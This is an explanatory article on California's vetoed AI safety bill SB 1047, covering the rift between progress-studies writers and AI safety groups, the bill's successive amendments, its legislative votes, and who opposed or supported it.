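# California's SB 1047 and the split between progress advocates and AI safety groups

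## Who were the progress advocates and the AI safety groups, and why might they have been allies?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies developing the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Its author was Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. The bill divided two movements that shared friends, habits of thought and a major funder. AI safety groups, which work to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, co-sponsored it. Many writers and think tanks in the progress movement, whose members want faster scientific and economic growth, opposed it.

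### The progress movement

In July 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe, published an article in The Atlantic calling for a new discipline, "Progress Studies". Cowen posted the core of the article that month on his blog, Marginal Revolution, as *We need a new science of progress* (2019). They used "progress" to mean the economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that have raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. They complained that knowledge of how such advances happen was scattered across fields. For example, anyone who wanted to know how to find and train gifted students would have to read psychometricians, sociologists, anthropologists and economists who seldom attend the same conferences. Their deeper aim was to speed up progress. *Progress Studies*, Baskin's interview with Cowen,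 traces the proposal to Cowen's 2011 book *The Great Stagnation*, which described the United States as stuck on a technological plateau.

Jason Crawford, a software engineer and startup founder, had been blogging about the history of technology since 2017. The blog "took over my life", he writes in the Roots of Progress Institute's profile *Jason Crawford*. He made it his full-time work, and by 2022 he had enough backing to start a nonprofit, which became the Roots of Progress Institute. Progress studies never quite became an academic discipline. At the movement's first conference, in Berkeley in October 2024, Collison said he had come to see progress studies more as an aesthetic, or "a vibe", according to a write-up collected in the institute's *Progress Conference 2024*.

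The progress advocates formed a loose coalition. Crawford described its strands in *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (June 2024), an exchange of letters with Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine. Some members are more or less libertarians who treat economic growth as a moral imperative. "Supply-side progressives" on the left want goods such as housing and energy to become plentiful, while others on the right advocate "American dynamism". YIMBYs ("yes in my back yard") campaign to legalise more housing. People in metascience want to reform how governments and foundations fund and manage research, and ecomodernists look to technology and growth to solve environmental problems.

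Their policy goals overlap a good deal. Crawford's list includes faster construction permits, a nuclear regulator that actually approves reactors, an easier path for new medicines and more immigration of talented people. Most of these are complaints about existing government policies and rules that people once defended on safety or environmental grounds. Progress advocates therefore already had bad precedents in mind when anyone proposed a new technology regulator.

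### The AI safety groups

Many organisations that work on catastrophic risk from AI have ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, often using quantitative estimates. Crawford describes its history as a chain of deductions. The philosopher Peter Singer argued that people should give wherever a donation helps most. Others made spreadsheets of lives saved per dollar. Still others counted future people as well as living ones, and concluded that preventing human extinction matters more than anything else.

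Collier, an effective altruist herself, disputes the sequence. She says that between about 2007 and 2009, Will MacAskill and Toby Ord were in Oxford promoting donations to the global poor at the same time as Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld were building the charity evaluator GiveWell and Eliezer Yudkowsky was debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether a superintelligent AI would wipe out humanity. She admits that this sounds like a quibble, but it bears on the later argument. Collier does not hold the longtermist view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and if she is right about the sequence, a person can worry about AI without first accepting that view.

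The safety group closest to SB 1047 was the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit co-founded by the researcher Dan Hendrycks. Its funding ties it firmly to effective altruism. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, announced $5.2 million for the center in *Center for AI Safety* (2022). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists another $1.4 million for a philosophy fellowship and research prizes, and Open Philanthropy added $4.0 million in April 2023. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) describes a final $1.9 million to cover roughly one more year. The grants total about $12.5 million, and Open Philanthropy had begun to withdraw before SB 1047 existed.

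A separate lobbying arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, co-sponsored the bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) names two other co-sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice was a youth group, founded by teenagers, that campaigned on AI. Economic Security California Action was a progressive nonprofit with no particular interest in existential risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* (2024), Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to the bill, credits the nonprofit's parent network with CalCompute, the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

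### What they had in common

Collier and Crawford first noted that both movements came out of circles of Californian technologists and policy-minded economists, and that both see technology as the main force shaping human life. Collier then told Crawford that his argument resembled an effective altruist one, because it claimed that technological progress had done more for human well-being than anything else in history and that people should therefore make it a priority. Crawford replied that he is neither a utilitarian nor an altruist, and that he wants progress for himself and for everyone he cares about. They had reached the same conclusion from different premises, which is usually enough for a political alliance.

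The two groups agreed on some particular policies. Collier called the overregulation of American nuclear power a terrible mistake. Both groups wanted far-UVC lamps, which kill airborne germs with ultraviolet light. Effective altruists like the lamps as a defence against an engineered pandemic, while progress people like them because ordinary colds and flu make people miss so many working days.

Some progress advocates and AI safety groups shared a funder, Open Philanthropy. Its *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance & Growth Fund* (2025) records almost $27 million in grants for housing reform since 2015 and over $20 million since 2021 for speeding up science and technology. Open Philanthropy was a founding donor of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank in the progress movement, and supported Roots of Progress in its early days. It was therefore funding a good part of the movement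 that would supply many of the bill's critics while also funding the Center for AI Safety. Collison contributed to the new fund, which started six months after the veto.

Nick Whitaker argued for an alliance in *The crux: collaboration* (2021). He said it would benefit both movements, because effective altruists want plenty of work done that people outside their movement could do. Dean Ball, a policy writer who had opposed SB 1047, still described the AI safety movement after the veto as broadly pro-science, techno-optimist and wary of heavy state intervention (quoted in Astral Codex Ten).

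### Where they parted

Crawford had been trying to locate the disagreement for years. In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and progress studies* (2021), where XR stands for existential risk, he pictured humanity in a car on a highway. Both sides agree that the trip is good and that faster is better, as long as the car doesn't crash. People worried about existential risk think the car is out of control and want a better grip on the wheel before anyone accelerates. Progress advocates think the car is already losing speed, and they want better steering too, but as a second priority.

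Crawford also worried about the arithmetic. If the future could hold a quadrillion people, cutting the chance of extinction by one in a million saves a billion lives in expectation, which seems to justify almost any sacrifice in the present. If faster growth could end poverty a century earlier, he asked, would the existential-risk camp give that up for a tiny gain in safety? He suspected that some would, and thought they had been misled by very large numbers.

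By 2024 he had turned this into a general point about method. Effective altruists, he told Collier, will trust a model even when it contradicts intuition and extrapolates far beyond its data, and many of them feel obliged to put a probability on everything. Progress people are more likely to invoke Knightian uncertainty, the economist Frank Knight's term for cases where nobody knows the odds, and to refuse to estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe. They also tend to share Friedrich Hayek's view that many people trying things in a market will discover more than a small group of expert planners.

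Collier conceded that spreadsheets leave things out and that numerical estimates of AI doom can lend false rigour. She still finds the exercise worthwhile because it forces her to check intuitions that often turn out wrong. But she did not accept that the question is unknowable. The case for AI risk, she said, rests on technologies that already exist and on how they might perform over the next few years or decades. Claiming total uncertainty means saying that nobody can tell whether to expect a singularity or centuries of business as usual. Her position seems stronger, because Crawford's objection has most force against forecasts about the distant future, and the people behind SB 1047 were talking about the next few generations of models.

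A second disagreement probably mattered more for legislation. According to Crawford, effective altruists see technological progress as nearly unstoppable, so even an all-out effort to slow it would perhaps give humanity a decade or two to prepare. Progress people see it as fragile, since most inventive periods in history were short and the one that began with the Industrial Revolution is the exception. If progress is unstoppable, an unnecessary safety law only adds some paperwork, but if it is fragile, the same law might hold back AI as regulation held back nuclear power. Collier, who found that example somewhat persuasive, noted that fear of reactors grew out of reasonable fears about nuclear weapons and fallout, and that people who raise an alarm cannot control how large the response will be.

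Collier also objected that societies can favour protective inventions over dangerous ones, an idea known as differential technological development, instead of choosing only between more progress and less. Crawford agreed in principle, but complained that he heard the idea praised in the abstract far more often than he saw anyone work out what it meant for a specific field. Without that work, he argued, it turns into calls to slow down or stop.

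He accepted thorough testing of AI models before release, monitoring after it, and something like responsible scaling policies, in which a developer plans ahead for the safeguards that more capable models will need. He also wanted society hardened against pandemics and cyberattacks, whether or not AI causes them. He opposed new government agencies to regulate AI, especially any that must approve a system before release or that demand proof of safety. He also opposed licences for specialised chips, computing clusters or training runs. Collier had no fixed position on these measures, but she thought a competent regulator could be good for an industry and gave aviation as an example.

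### Scott Wiener and the beginnings of the bill

Wiener was as well placed as anyone to carry an AI safety bill without alarming the progress movement. In 2017, his first year in the state senate, he passed SB 35, which speeds up housing approvals in cities that miss their building targets. His office's *Senator Wiener's Work on Transportation & Housing* credits the law with many thousands of homes. The next year he tried to override local zoning near public transport and failed, but he kept trying, and a version passed in 2025. Mother Jones' *Scott Wiener Defeated California's NIMBYs. Can He Fix America's Housing Crisis?* (2025) calls him something of a celebrity among people who want to deregulate housing. It also quotes the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, co-author of *Abundance*, giving him much of the credit for shifting the politics of the issue. As a city supervisor, Wiener had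 also taken a fairly relaxed line on Uber and Airbnb. He won a seat in Congress in November 2026, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

Wiener described the bill's origin on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025). People he trusted, some at AI companies and some startup founders, asked him to talk about AI safety. He then went to a series of dinners and salons in San Francisco, where guests said they were excited about the technology but uneasy that safety depended on voluntary pledges. Cade Metz and Cecilia Kang, in a New York Times report syndicated in the NZ Herald in August 2024, described the guests as young researchers, entrepreneurs, activists and amateur philosophers.

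In September 2023 Scott Wiener published an outline, SB 294, as an intent bill, which cannot become law as it stands and is used to invite comment. According to his office's *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2023), developers of the most advanced models would have to test them for dangers and disclose their safety plans, and would face strong liability if they failed to take precautions. Wiener says he texted the link to venture capitalists and senior technology people, including some he expected to dislike it, and heard almost nothing back. He then sent a draft of SB 1047 to several people who later opposed it, some of whom called it reasonable. He has not named them. He introduced the bill in February 2024.

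Hostile accounts give the Center for AI Safety the main role. Pirate Wires' *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* asserts that Hendrycks and the center effectively drafted the bill. It also quotes the center's policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, who said the center had set up its lobbying arm after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Wiener told the New York Times that he wrote the bill with input from that arm. The 2023 outline suggests a somewhat wider but still small circle. Wiener's office had consulted the Alignment Research Center, another safety group, and quoted three outsiders in support, two who led safety research and one investor. The outline mentions nobody from a progress think tank.

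### The terms of the argument

SB 294 singled out frontier models, general-purpose models among the most capable of their time, and identified them by the computing power used to train them. To train a model, a developer runs huge quantities of text through a network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights or parameters, until its predictions improve. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters times the number of text fragments in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate the total before training starts, but computing power is only an indirect measure of danger.

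A developer can keep a model's trained weights on its own servers and sell access, which lets it watch for misuse and withdraw the model, or it can publish the weights. Anyone can then run the open-weight model (often called "open source"), retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw it. Making developers legally responsible for what a model does later therefore places the greatest burden on those who publish weights. Small companies and academics depend on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own.

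That duty is liability, or legal responsibility for harm. Under ordinary negligence law, someone who injures another person by failing to take reasonable care has to pay damages. A court examines the conduct after the harm, whereas licensing requires an official's approval beforehand. Wiener has described SB 1047 as "a liability law" under which a developer that skipped safety testing could be held liable if something went wrong. By that description, the bill was fairly different from the approval regime Crawford feared. But earlier versions also created a new state agency, and critics told the New York Times that companies would have to legally promise that a model was safe before releasing it. Such a promise would be close to the demand for proof that Crawford had ruled out.

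## What would SB 1047 have required, and how did it change?

SB 1047 went through ten amended versions in under seven months, so an objection that was accurate in April could be out of date by August. The first version would have required developers either to establish that a model could not help cause a catastrophe or to work under heavy precautions. The final version would have required them to take reasonable care, a standard courts already know.

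In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that promotes it, while a legislator must introduce it. SB 1047's three co-sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it in their letters, which appear in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024), a page that collects the bill's versions and committee papers. The Center for AI Safety quoted METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, as writing that it was "no longer obvious" that systems beyond GPT-4 would be unable to copy themselves or cause catastrophic harm. Encode Justice stressed how few companies the bill would affect. Economic Security California Action wrote about market power and complained that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to both cloud computing and large models.

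### The February version

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in its 7 February 2024 text, defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. Encode Justice said such a model would cost $100 million or more and noted that none was yet public.

A second clause also covered models that used less computing power if developers could reasonably expect them to perform about as well on the usual benchmarks. A weak score on one benchmark did not exempt a model. The 8 April version, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), fixed the standard at the performance of a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The computing power needed to meet a fixed standard falls as training methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a developer in 2027 could meet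 it with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and the bill would reach many more companies than it did at the start.

The February duties turned on what the bill called a "hazardous capability". A model had one if someone could use it to bring about any of these harms, and if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without such a model:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that caused mass casualties
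- cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously, in ways that would be criminal for a human
- other threats to public safety of comparable severity

A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on new data.

Before training a model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. It could also make one if the model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model already known to be harmless. A developer that made the determination had to certify its reasons,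 under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

This is the part of the bill that most resembled the demand for proof that Crawford opposed. It was still some way from a licence, because the developer made the finding itself and no official had to approve it. A developer that could not make the finding could also go ahead and train, as long as it took on a list of duties. It had to:

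- protect the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers
- be able to shut the model down promptly
- write and follow a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" against critical harms
- test the finished model, and put safeguards in place before releasing it
- certify its compliance every year, and report safety incidents within 72 hours

It could not start training, or release the model, while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

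The shutdown duty was a problem for anyone who publishes model weights, because nobody can recall downloaded copies. The bill defined "full shutdown" as stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the custody or control of "a person", but did not make clear which person.

The Frontier Model Division would have been part of the state's Department of Technology. It would have reviewed developers' certifications, published summaries, advised the Attorney General on violations, accredited outside inspectors and charged fees to cover its costs. It would have had no power to veto a model, but developers without a positive safety determination would have had to implement "all covered guidance", which included any guidance the division issued.

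The Attorney General would have been responsible for enforcement and required to sue when there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was breaking the law. A court could have fined a developer up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 percent for a later one. It could also have ordered the developer to delete the model and its weights.

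The bill would also have regulated operators of very large computing clusters, those capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. (A cluster of that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations.) Operators would have had to check any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, record the customer's identity, business purpose and means of payment, and be able to shut down the customer's work in an emergency. Cluster operators and developers that sold access to covered models would also have had to publish uniform prices, so that the biggest firms could not give favoured customers better terms. Economic Security California Action had argued for this clause.

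The bill would have protected employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the law. It would also have required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create CalCompute, a public computing cluster, once the legislature funded it.

### The amendments

FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists amended versions of SB 1047 from 20 March; 8, 16 and 30 April; 16 May; 5 and 20 June; 3 July; and 19 and 22 August.

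The April changes mostly eased the safety determination. Under the 8 April text, a developer that made a wrong determination in good faith would be excused if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped running the model until it complied. The next version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", a more accurate name because in practice it released the developer from most of the other duties. The same version put the annual certification under penalty of perjury too.

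Amendments in June removed the exemption, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for its June 18 hearing. The bill no longer required developers to consider whether they could rule out a dangerous capability before the model existed, but it now applied the full set of duties to every developer of a covered model. The amendments also placed the Frontier Model Division under a new Board of Frontier Models, provided for updates to the definition of a covered model from 2027, and introduced yearly outside audits from 2028.

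On 8 April, the bill's definition of a covered model still had no dollar figure, though Encode Justice had estimated that such a model would cost $100 million. Later amendments required a covered model to exceed both 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing at market prices. They also removed the equal-capability clause. Together, the amendments reversed how the bill's coverage would have changed over time. Computing gets cheaper, so $100 million buys more operations each year, and a model of a given size would eventually have dropped out of the law. *Guide to SB 1047*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy closely, notes that the operations test could exclude models but could not bring in one that cost less than $100 million.

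The $10 million threshold applied to fine-tuning. Under the February text, any modified copy of a model counted as a derivative, however much work went into it, and the duties stayed with the original developer. Under the later text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

### Anthropic's requests and the August changes

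Anthropic, a San Francisco company that trains frontier models, entered the negotiation in July. On July 23, it sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee (Anthropic, 2024). Anthropic asked legislators to rely on deterrence by holding companies responsible for catastrophes they cause. It argued that the state should not decide what companies must do to prevent catastrophes that are still hypothetical while the industry is still working out best practice. It also objected to the Frontier Model Division.

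The committee passed the bill with amendments on 15 August, and the new text appeared on the 19th. Successive summaries on the CalMatters page show what changed:

- A statement of compliance to the Attorney General replaced the certification under penalty of perjury.
- The Frontier Model Division was gone, although the board stayed.
- The ban on release now applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "will" cause or "materially" enable a critical harm, where the July text had "can cause or enable".
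- The first audits moved forward from 2028 to 2026, which made the bill stricter.

Removing the perjury provision mattered more to the debate over the bill than to its legal effect. Perjury requires a deliberate falsehood, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime. Critics had nonetheless warned that developers could go to jail over errors in their safety filings, according to an essay published by Brookings, a Washington think tank.

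The other famous change replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", the negligence standard. Reasonable assurance had no settled meaning in this field, and a court might have read it as close to a guarantee. The Brookings essay concluded that the change probably made the bill less rigorous about safety but more legally certain, which seems right. Under the final text, courts would also have had to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how it compared with those of developers of similar models, and how carefully the developer had investigated the risks. No single factor was decisive. A developer would have had a decent defence if it matched the industry's normal practice, but would have struggled to defend itself if it fell well below that.

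Some of the work planned for the abolished division remained in the bill. The state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing thresholds, written binding rules for auditors and issued safety guidance every year, all subject to the board's approval. The nine-member board would have included people from the open-source community and the AI industry, as well as experts on weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. Developers would only have had to "consider" the guidance, whereas the February text would have required them to implement it.

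Anthropic got roughly half of what it wanted on enforcement before harm. Under the final August text, the Attorney General could seek the large penalty only for a violation that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. For other violations, the Attorney General could still seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. The February text had allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat, but had put no such limit on the fine. In the final text, the duties to write protocols and undergo audits applied whether or not any harm occurred.

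According to THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), the new text addressed objections to the division and pre-harm enforcement, among others. Anthropic wrote to Newsom on 21 August that the bill was now "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". The company thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain and still found some provisions concerning or ambiguous.

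### The first and final versions compared

The last version is the enrolled text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in the form that went to the governor.

| Subject | February 2024 | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar capability | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing; the agency resets the operations figure from 2027 |
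| Fine-tuned copies | Always derivatives of the original | A new covered model at 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million |
| Before training | Decide whether a positive safety determination is possible; if not, adopt precautions | Adopt precautions and a safety protocol in every case |
| Standard for the protocol | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
| Filings | Certification to the Frontier Model Division, under penalty of perjury for the safety determination | Yearly statement of compliance to the Attorney General; the developer publishes its protocol with redactions |
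| Outside audits | "As appropriate" | Every year from 2026 |
| Shutdown | All copies and derivatives held by "a person" | Only what the developer controls |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models and Government Operations Agency |
| Maximum fine | 10 percent of development cost without labour, then 30 percent | 10 percent of the cost of training compute, then 30 percent; needs harm or imminent threat |
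| Injunctions | Need harm or imminent threat | Available for any violation |
| Computing providers | Customer checks and public prices | Customer checks only |
| Whistleblowers | Employees who report violations | Also contractors, unpaid safety advisers and officers, and reports of serious danger where no law is broken |
| CalCompute | Consultants create the cluster | A 14-member consortium plans it and reports by 2026 |

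The whistleblower section is the only part that clearly expanded. The final version protected employees who warned about models too small to be covered by the rest of the bill. It also required developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who used it.

### Who would have owed what: an example

Suppose a firm trains a model using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which cost $150 million at market prices, and publishes the weights. A second firm downloads them and spends $12 million on computing to fine-tune the model for its own customers.

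The first firm is a developer of a covered model because it exceeds both thresholds. Before training, it must secure its systems, build in a way to shut down any version of the model it controls, and write a protocol that includes tests for critical harms and addresses modifications by other people. Before publishing the model, it must carry out an assessment, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It may not publish if there is still an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative will cause or materially enable a critical harm. After publication, it must undergo audits and submit yearly statements, but it does not have to shut down copies on other people's machines.

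The second firm's position depends on the price of computing. The first firm paid $5 million for every 10²⁵ operations. At that rate, the second firm's $12 million buys 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ even though the firm has spent more than $10 million. Its version is therefore a derivative of the first firm's model. The second firm is not a developer under the bill, which does not require a protocol, audit or statement from it. It must still take ordinary care under California's general negligence law, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee described in its analysis and the bill did not change.

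If the market price of computing were a fifth lower, the same $12 million would buy 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The second firm would then have made its own covered model and would have all the duties of a developer for it.

Now suppose a criminal uses the second firm's derivative in a cyberattack on the power grid that does $600 million of damage. The first firm would be liable only if the Attorney General showed that it had broken the law, most likely by failing to take reasonable care before it published the weights. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere, so the firm could argue that the model had revealed nothing more. If the firm lost, it could be fined up to $15 million for a first violation, a tenth of what the computing cost, and up to $45 million for a later one. It could also owe damages, including punitive damages, and these might well be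 much larger than the fine.

The example also shows what looks like a drafting error. The final definition of a derivative includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $8 million would be neither a covered model nor a derivative. The legislature almost certainly didn't mean that, because removing a model's safeguards may cost far less than $10 million. In his summary, Mowshowitz assumes the sensible reading, that a fine-tuned copy remains a derivative until it passes the thresholds. A court might have agreed with him, since the bill told judges to interpret it liberally. Under either reading, the first firm would have had to consider such modifications in its own testing.

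### The votes

Opposition in the legislature grew as the bill became milder. Three Senate committees passed it in April and May with no votes against, and the full Senate approved it 32 to 1 on 21 May. Assembly committees then passed it 8 to 0 in June, 9 to 1 in early July and 11 to 3 in August.

Published accounts disagree about the two final votes. Ghaffary (2024), in a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune, put the Assembly vote on 28 August at 41 to 9, while the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gave 49 to 15. The official roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) is 48 to 16. The 41 to 9 count was probably taken before every member had voted, since 41 is a bare majority in the 80-seat chamber. Two Republicans voted for the bill and seven Democrats against it.

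The bill went back to the Senate because the Assembly had changed the text, and the Senate accepted the changes on 29 August. Wiener's office reported the vote as 29 to 9 in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, but the legislative history lists it as 30 to 9. The bill reached Newsom on 9 September, and he vetoed it on 29 September.

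## Which progress-aligned writers and organisations opposed the bill, backed it or stayed out?

Much of the opposition to SB 1047 in the name of innovation came from outside the progress movement, from trade associations that represented their member companies and from investors with money in AI startups. The movement's own writers and think tanks were a smaller group, and they did not all take the same side.

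### Dean Ball and Tyler Cowen

Ball attacked the bill the week it was introduced, in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional. He wrote that he liked Wiener's stance on housing, but he thought the bill would apply the precautionary principle (roughly, that nobody may try a new technology until they have shown it is safe) to all AI development and effectively outlaw new open-source models. Ball was apparently at Stanford's Hoover Institution then. By the time of the veto, he was a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, according to Lawfare.

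He wrote and spoke about the bill for almost eight months. In August he debated Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety on a podcast. He agreed that the August amendments had improved the bill, but in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* he still called it "a light attack on foundational elements of the digital economy". The elements he meant were the freedom to release software without permission and the liability waivers that open-source developers rely on. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, he described the bill as sweeping, although its supporters had repeatedly called it "light touch".

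Cowen gave Ball's criticism a bigger audience. In February he linked to the first post, which annoyed Zvi Mowshowitz, whose complaint Ball quotes in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*. In April Cowen published a short critique that Ball had emailed him, *Dean Ball on the new California AI bill (from my email)*. In it, Ball dismissed models that commit crimes on their own as "the stuff of science fiction, codified in law". He also asked whether Steve Jobs and Steve Wozniak would have founded Apple if required to guarantee that nobody would use their computers for serious crimes. Ball put the damage from models' crimes at tens of millions of dollars, but the bill's threshold was $500 million.

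Cowen added no comment to the email, and his own position is less clear. Mowshowitz's guide to the bill names him and Ball among the people who warned that a new regulator would go looking for things to regulate, but Mowshowitz supported the bill and paraphrases Cowen's warning without quoting him. Cowen certainly wanted AI to advance quickly. In August 2024 he worried that universities give too little credit to people who improve language models, and that this might slow AI down. He probably agreed with much of what Ball wrote, but it is not established that he made a statement against SB 1047 in his own name.

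### The June coalition letter

In June 2024 ten people signed a letter to Wiener and the legislature, which the International Center for Law & Economics has published. They were:

- Neil Chilson and Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute
- Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute
- Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation
- Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics
- Jessica Melugin of the Competitive Enterprise Institute
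- Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute
- Lisa B. Nelson of ALEC Action
- Nathan Leamer of the Digital First Project
- Vance Ginn, a former chief economist of the White House budget office

They asked for substantial changes to the bill or for Wiener to withdraw it, mainly because they thought it would burden startups and gradually end open-source AI near the frontier. They also objected to the limited duty exemption, which amendments removed that same month.

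The list is more free-market than progress-minded. Several of these organisations would probably have opposed a new state technology regulator in any industry. The Abundance Institute, which promotes emerging technologies, is the closest to the progress movement. Thierer is also close, having argued for years for "permissionless innovation", the freedom to try new technologies without prior approval. Ball used the same phrase against the bill in August.

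Castro was also a vice president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank for science and technology policy. He welcomed the veto on the day Newsom announced it. He said in ITIF's *Governor Newsom's Veto of CA AI Legislation Is a Win for Innovation* (2024) that the proposed safety measures "lacked an evidence-based foundation".

### The Foundation for American Innovation and the Alliance for the Future

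The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the technology-friendly right, described the bill as "ostensibly reasonable measures within a chillingly vague enforcement regime". Chamber of Progress quoted the statement on an undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. Jon Askonas, a senior fellow at the foundation, objected on the same page that open-source developers would be liable indefinitely for what other people did when they retrained a model. The page still describes the perjury clause and the Frontier Model Division, so both criticisms were of a version from before the August amendments.

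The same page lists the Alliance for the Future, a small advocacy group led by Brian Chau that campaigned against AI regulation. Chau's newsletter, From the New World, was far harsher than the coalition letter. A summer post called the Center for AI Safety "an extremist organization" and predicted rule by "unelected decels". ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) After the August amendments, its post *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* conceded that the text had "genuinely improved in some ways", above all on criminal liability. Chau still opposed the bill because he thought it punished AI research when it should have punished people who misuse AI.

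### Trade associations and investors

The Chamber of Progress calls itself a centre-left coalition for technology industry policy and, despite its name, is not part of the progress movement. It has corporate partners, though it says they have no vote on its positions. Its campaign page lists the Foundation for American Innovation and the Alliance for the Future under "Industry Groups", alongside the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the trade association TechNet. Anyone relying on that page would confuse a think tank's argument with a company's interest.

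On 28 August, the day of the Assembly vote, eight organisations, most of them business groups, signed a letter urging Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) lists the signatories as Chamber of Progress, the Bay Area Council, Context Fund, Engine, NetChoice, the R Street Institute, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and TechFreedom. R Street also joined a letter from think tanks, so the division between the two groups was not strict. CalChamber (2024) reported on 9 August that the California Chamber of Commerce led another coalition of business and industry groups.

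Investors were at least as vocal. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, both issued open letters. Wiener went to Y Combinator's headquarters in July to defend the bill before a sceptical audience. The next speaker, the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, told the audience that he would struggle to know how to comply with it.

By late August some investors were attacking anyone in the industry who broke with the opposition to the bill, and Mowshowitz collected their reactions in *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*. When Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably exceeded its costs, Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, warned the company that its customers would notice how "decelerationist" it was. Even Chau said the hostility made him uncomfortable and warned of purity spirals, in which members of a group compete to show the most loyalty.

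Mowshowitz supported the bill and chose which posts to quote, so his round-ups cannot show how common each view was. But he quoted both opponents and allies, usually in their own words, and the posts he quoted are the best evidence of where several people stood.

### The supporters

Wiener presented the bill in terms a progress advocate might have used. "I want this to be light touch," he said in Transformer's *Wiener*, adding that he did not want to cover startups or smaller models. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) named Mowshowitz and Scott Alexander as writers who had supported the bill.

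Mowshowitz did the most to defend the bill in public. In the spring he answered the first wave of criticism in *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, an article for Collier's magazine. In his long guide to the August text, he called the bill "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get" and ended by urging legislators to pass it, though he would have preferred a stronger one.

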